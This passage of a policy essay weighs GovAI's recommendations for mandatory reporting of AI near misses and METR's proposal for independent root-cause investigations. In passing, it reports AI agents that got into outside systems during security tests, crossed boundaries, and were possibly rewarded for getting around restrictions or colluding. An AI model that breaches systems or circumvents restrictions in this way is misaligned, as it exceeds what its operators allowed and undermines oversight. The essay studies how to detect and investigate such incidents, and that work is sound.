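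Anthropic, Meta and Google belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and all three had models that got into outside systems during Irregular's tests. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was one of the last major developers to disclose a lapse. The Forum's exchanges are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three companies had warned one another earlier.

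### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI wants the law to do more of this work. Its policy brief of September 2026 makes seven recommendations to governments, and developers could raise a serious objection to each:

| Recommendation | Main objection | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | The count would make careful developers look dangerous | Publish how many runs each developer searched, and how |
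| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Reports would reveal unreleased models and trade secrets | Regulators can keep those details confidential, and one model behind the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | The findings would help people sue the developer | Keep the findings out of civil lawsuits but leave the underlying evidence available |
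| Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it | Tracing threatens users' privacy, and an agent could remove a label | Keep connection records outside the agent's reach and search them only after a complaint |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Storage is expensive, and logs may contain personal information | Start with tests that involve no customers, and set a date for deletion |
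| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | Careless companies would escape punishment | Exclude deliberate and repeated violations, and leave victims' claims intact |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out and share the lessons | Competitors that exchange information may break competition law | Exchange lessons through a neutral body, without prices, customers or launch dates |

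The first objection is that a developer that searches its records more thoroughly will report more near misses and so look less safe. Suppose two developers each run a million tests, and agents cross a boundary in 50 of each developer's runs. The first developer searches all its records and the second searches a tenth. If each search finds four out of five of the crossings in the records it covers, the first developer reports 40 and the second reports 4, so the second looks ten times safer because it searched less. Dividing each count by the number of runs searched gives 40 per million for both.

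Even that figure depends on how good the search is. Anthropic said how many runs it had searched in July, but its review missed the January case with Claude Opus 4.6, which the company disclosed on 9 September. That first review therefore found at most three of four incidents. A developer can estimate its miss rate by planting known examples in the records and counting how many its reviewers find. Regulators should get that estimate before they compare companies.

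Liability is a harder problem. A pilot mainly fears the FAA, so the FAA can give pilots a good reason to report by waiving its own penalties. An AI developer may have broken no reporting rule when it has a near miss. It probably worries more about lawsuits and the reactions of customers and the press, which a state cannot prevent by waiving its own fine.

US law on air accidents offers a stronger model. Lawyers may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a civil claim for damages, although they can still use the facts and question witnesses. A similar rule for near-miss reports would let engineers write frankly about what they got wrong. An affected party could still demand the logs and sue over the same event. This rule would protect the developer less than full immunity, but full immunity would prevent the affected party from recovering damages.

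A safe harbour for AI would also need a shorter deadline than aviation's 10 days. Under that deadline, OpenAI would have had until 7 July, the day it restarted its evaluations, to report the alert of 27 June. The period should also start when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, as it does in New York. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible because a government could try a deadline and see whether reports arrive earlier and contain more detail. With so few developers, though, only a large change would show that the safe harbour was responsible.

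Competition law is probably the easiest obstacle to overcome. Authorities worry when competitors discuss prices or agree to hold back products, and a warning about a faulty test environment involves neither. In 2015, Congress gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information on cyber threats, which sets a precedent for protecting near-miss reports in the same way. An agreement among developers to pause training after a near miss would be riskier because it would limit what they sell, so they would need to ask the authorities first.

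### METR's proposal for investigations

METR's proposal doesn't depend on governments adopting GovAI's ideas. Developers would systematically log every case of serious misbehaviour and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them closely. Investigators would try to establish why the agent misbehaved, whether several agents colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances.

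The researchers would need far more access than METR and Redwood had during their six days at OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists requests for investigators to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts or test environments, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The most thorough investigations would use ablation tests, in which a developer repeats the training without part of the data and checks whether the behaviour disappears. These tests could show a cause that does not appear in any transcript, but repeating a large training run would be extremely expensive. Investigators could start with smaller models, but the behaviour might appear only in large ones.

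Developers will object that their training data is among their most valuable secrets, but researchers may not need to take copies of it. They could write a question, such as how often an agent was rewarded after getting around a restriction, and have software on the developer's machines return a number and some examples. The developer could redact trade secrets from the examples and still report the number.

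If a company decides which cases in its log are the worst, it can send investigators to the ones that embarrass it least. An outside reviewer should be able to read the whole log and choose which cases to investigate. The selection should include near misses, which may teach more than an incident with an obvious cause.

Investigators who depend on a company's goodwill may also be too gentle with it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve the public report, but each could withdraw silently before agreeing to release its private information. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. One reader of the report commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company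 needs the evaluation.

A legal duty like the one GovAI recommends would change that balance, because a company could no longer leave halfway through. It would work best if the regulator chose the investigators and paid them from a fee on all large developers, so that no investigator had to please the company under review. The regulator would also have to find enough qualified people who don't work for a developer or rely on one for model access.
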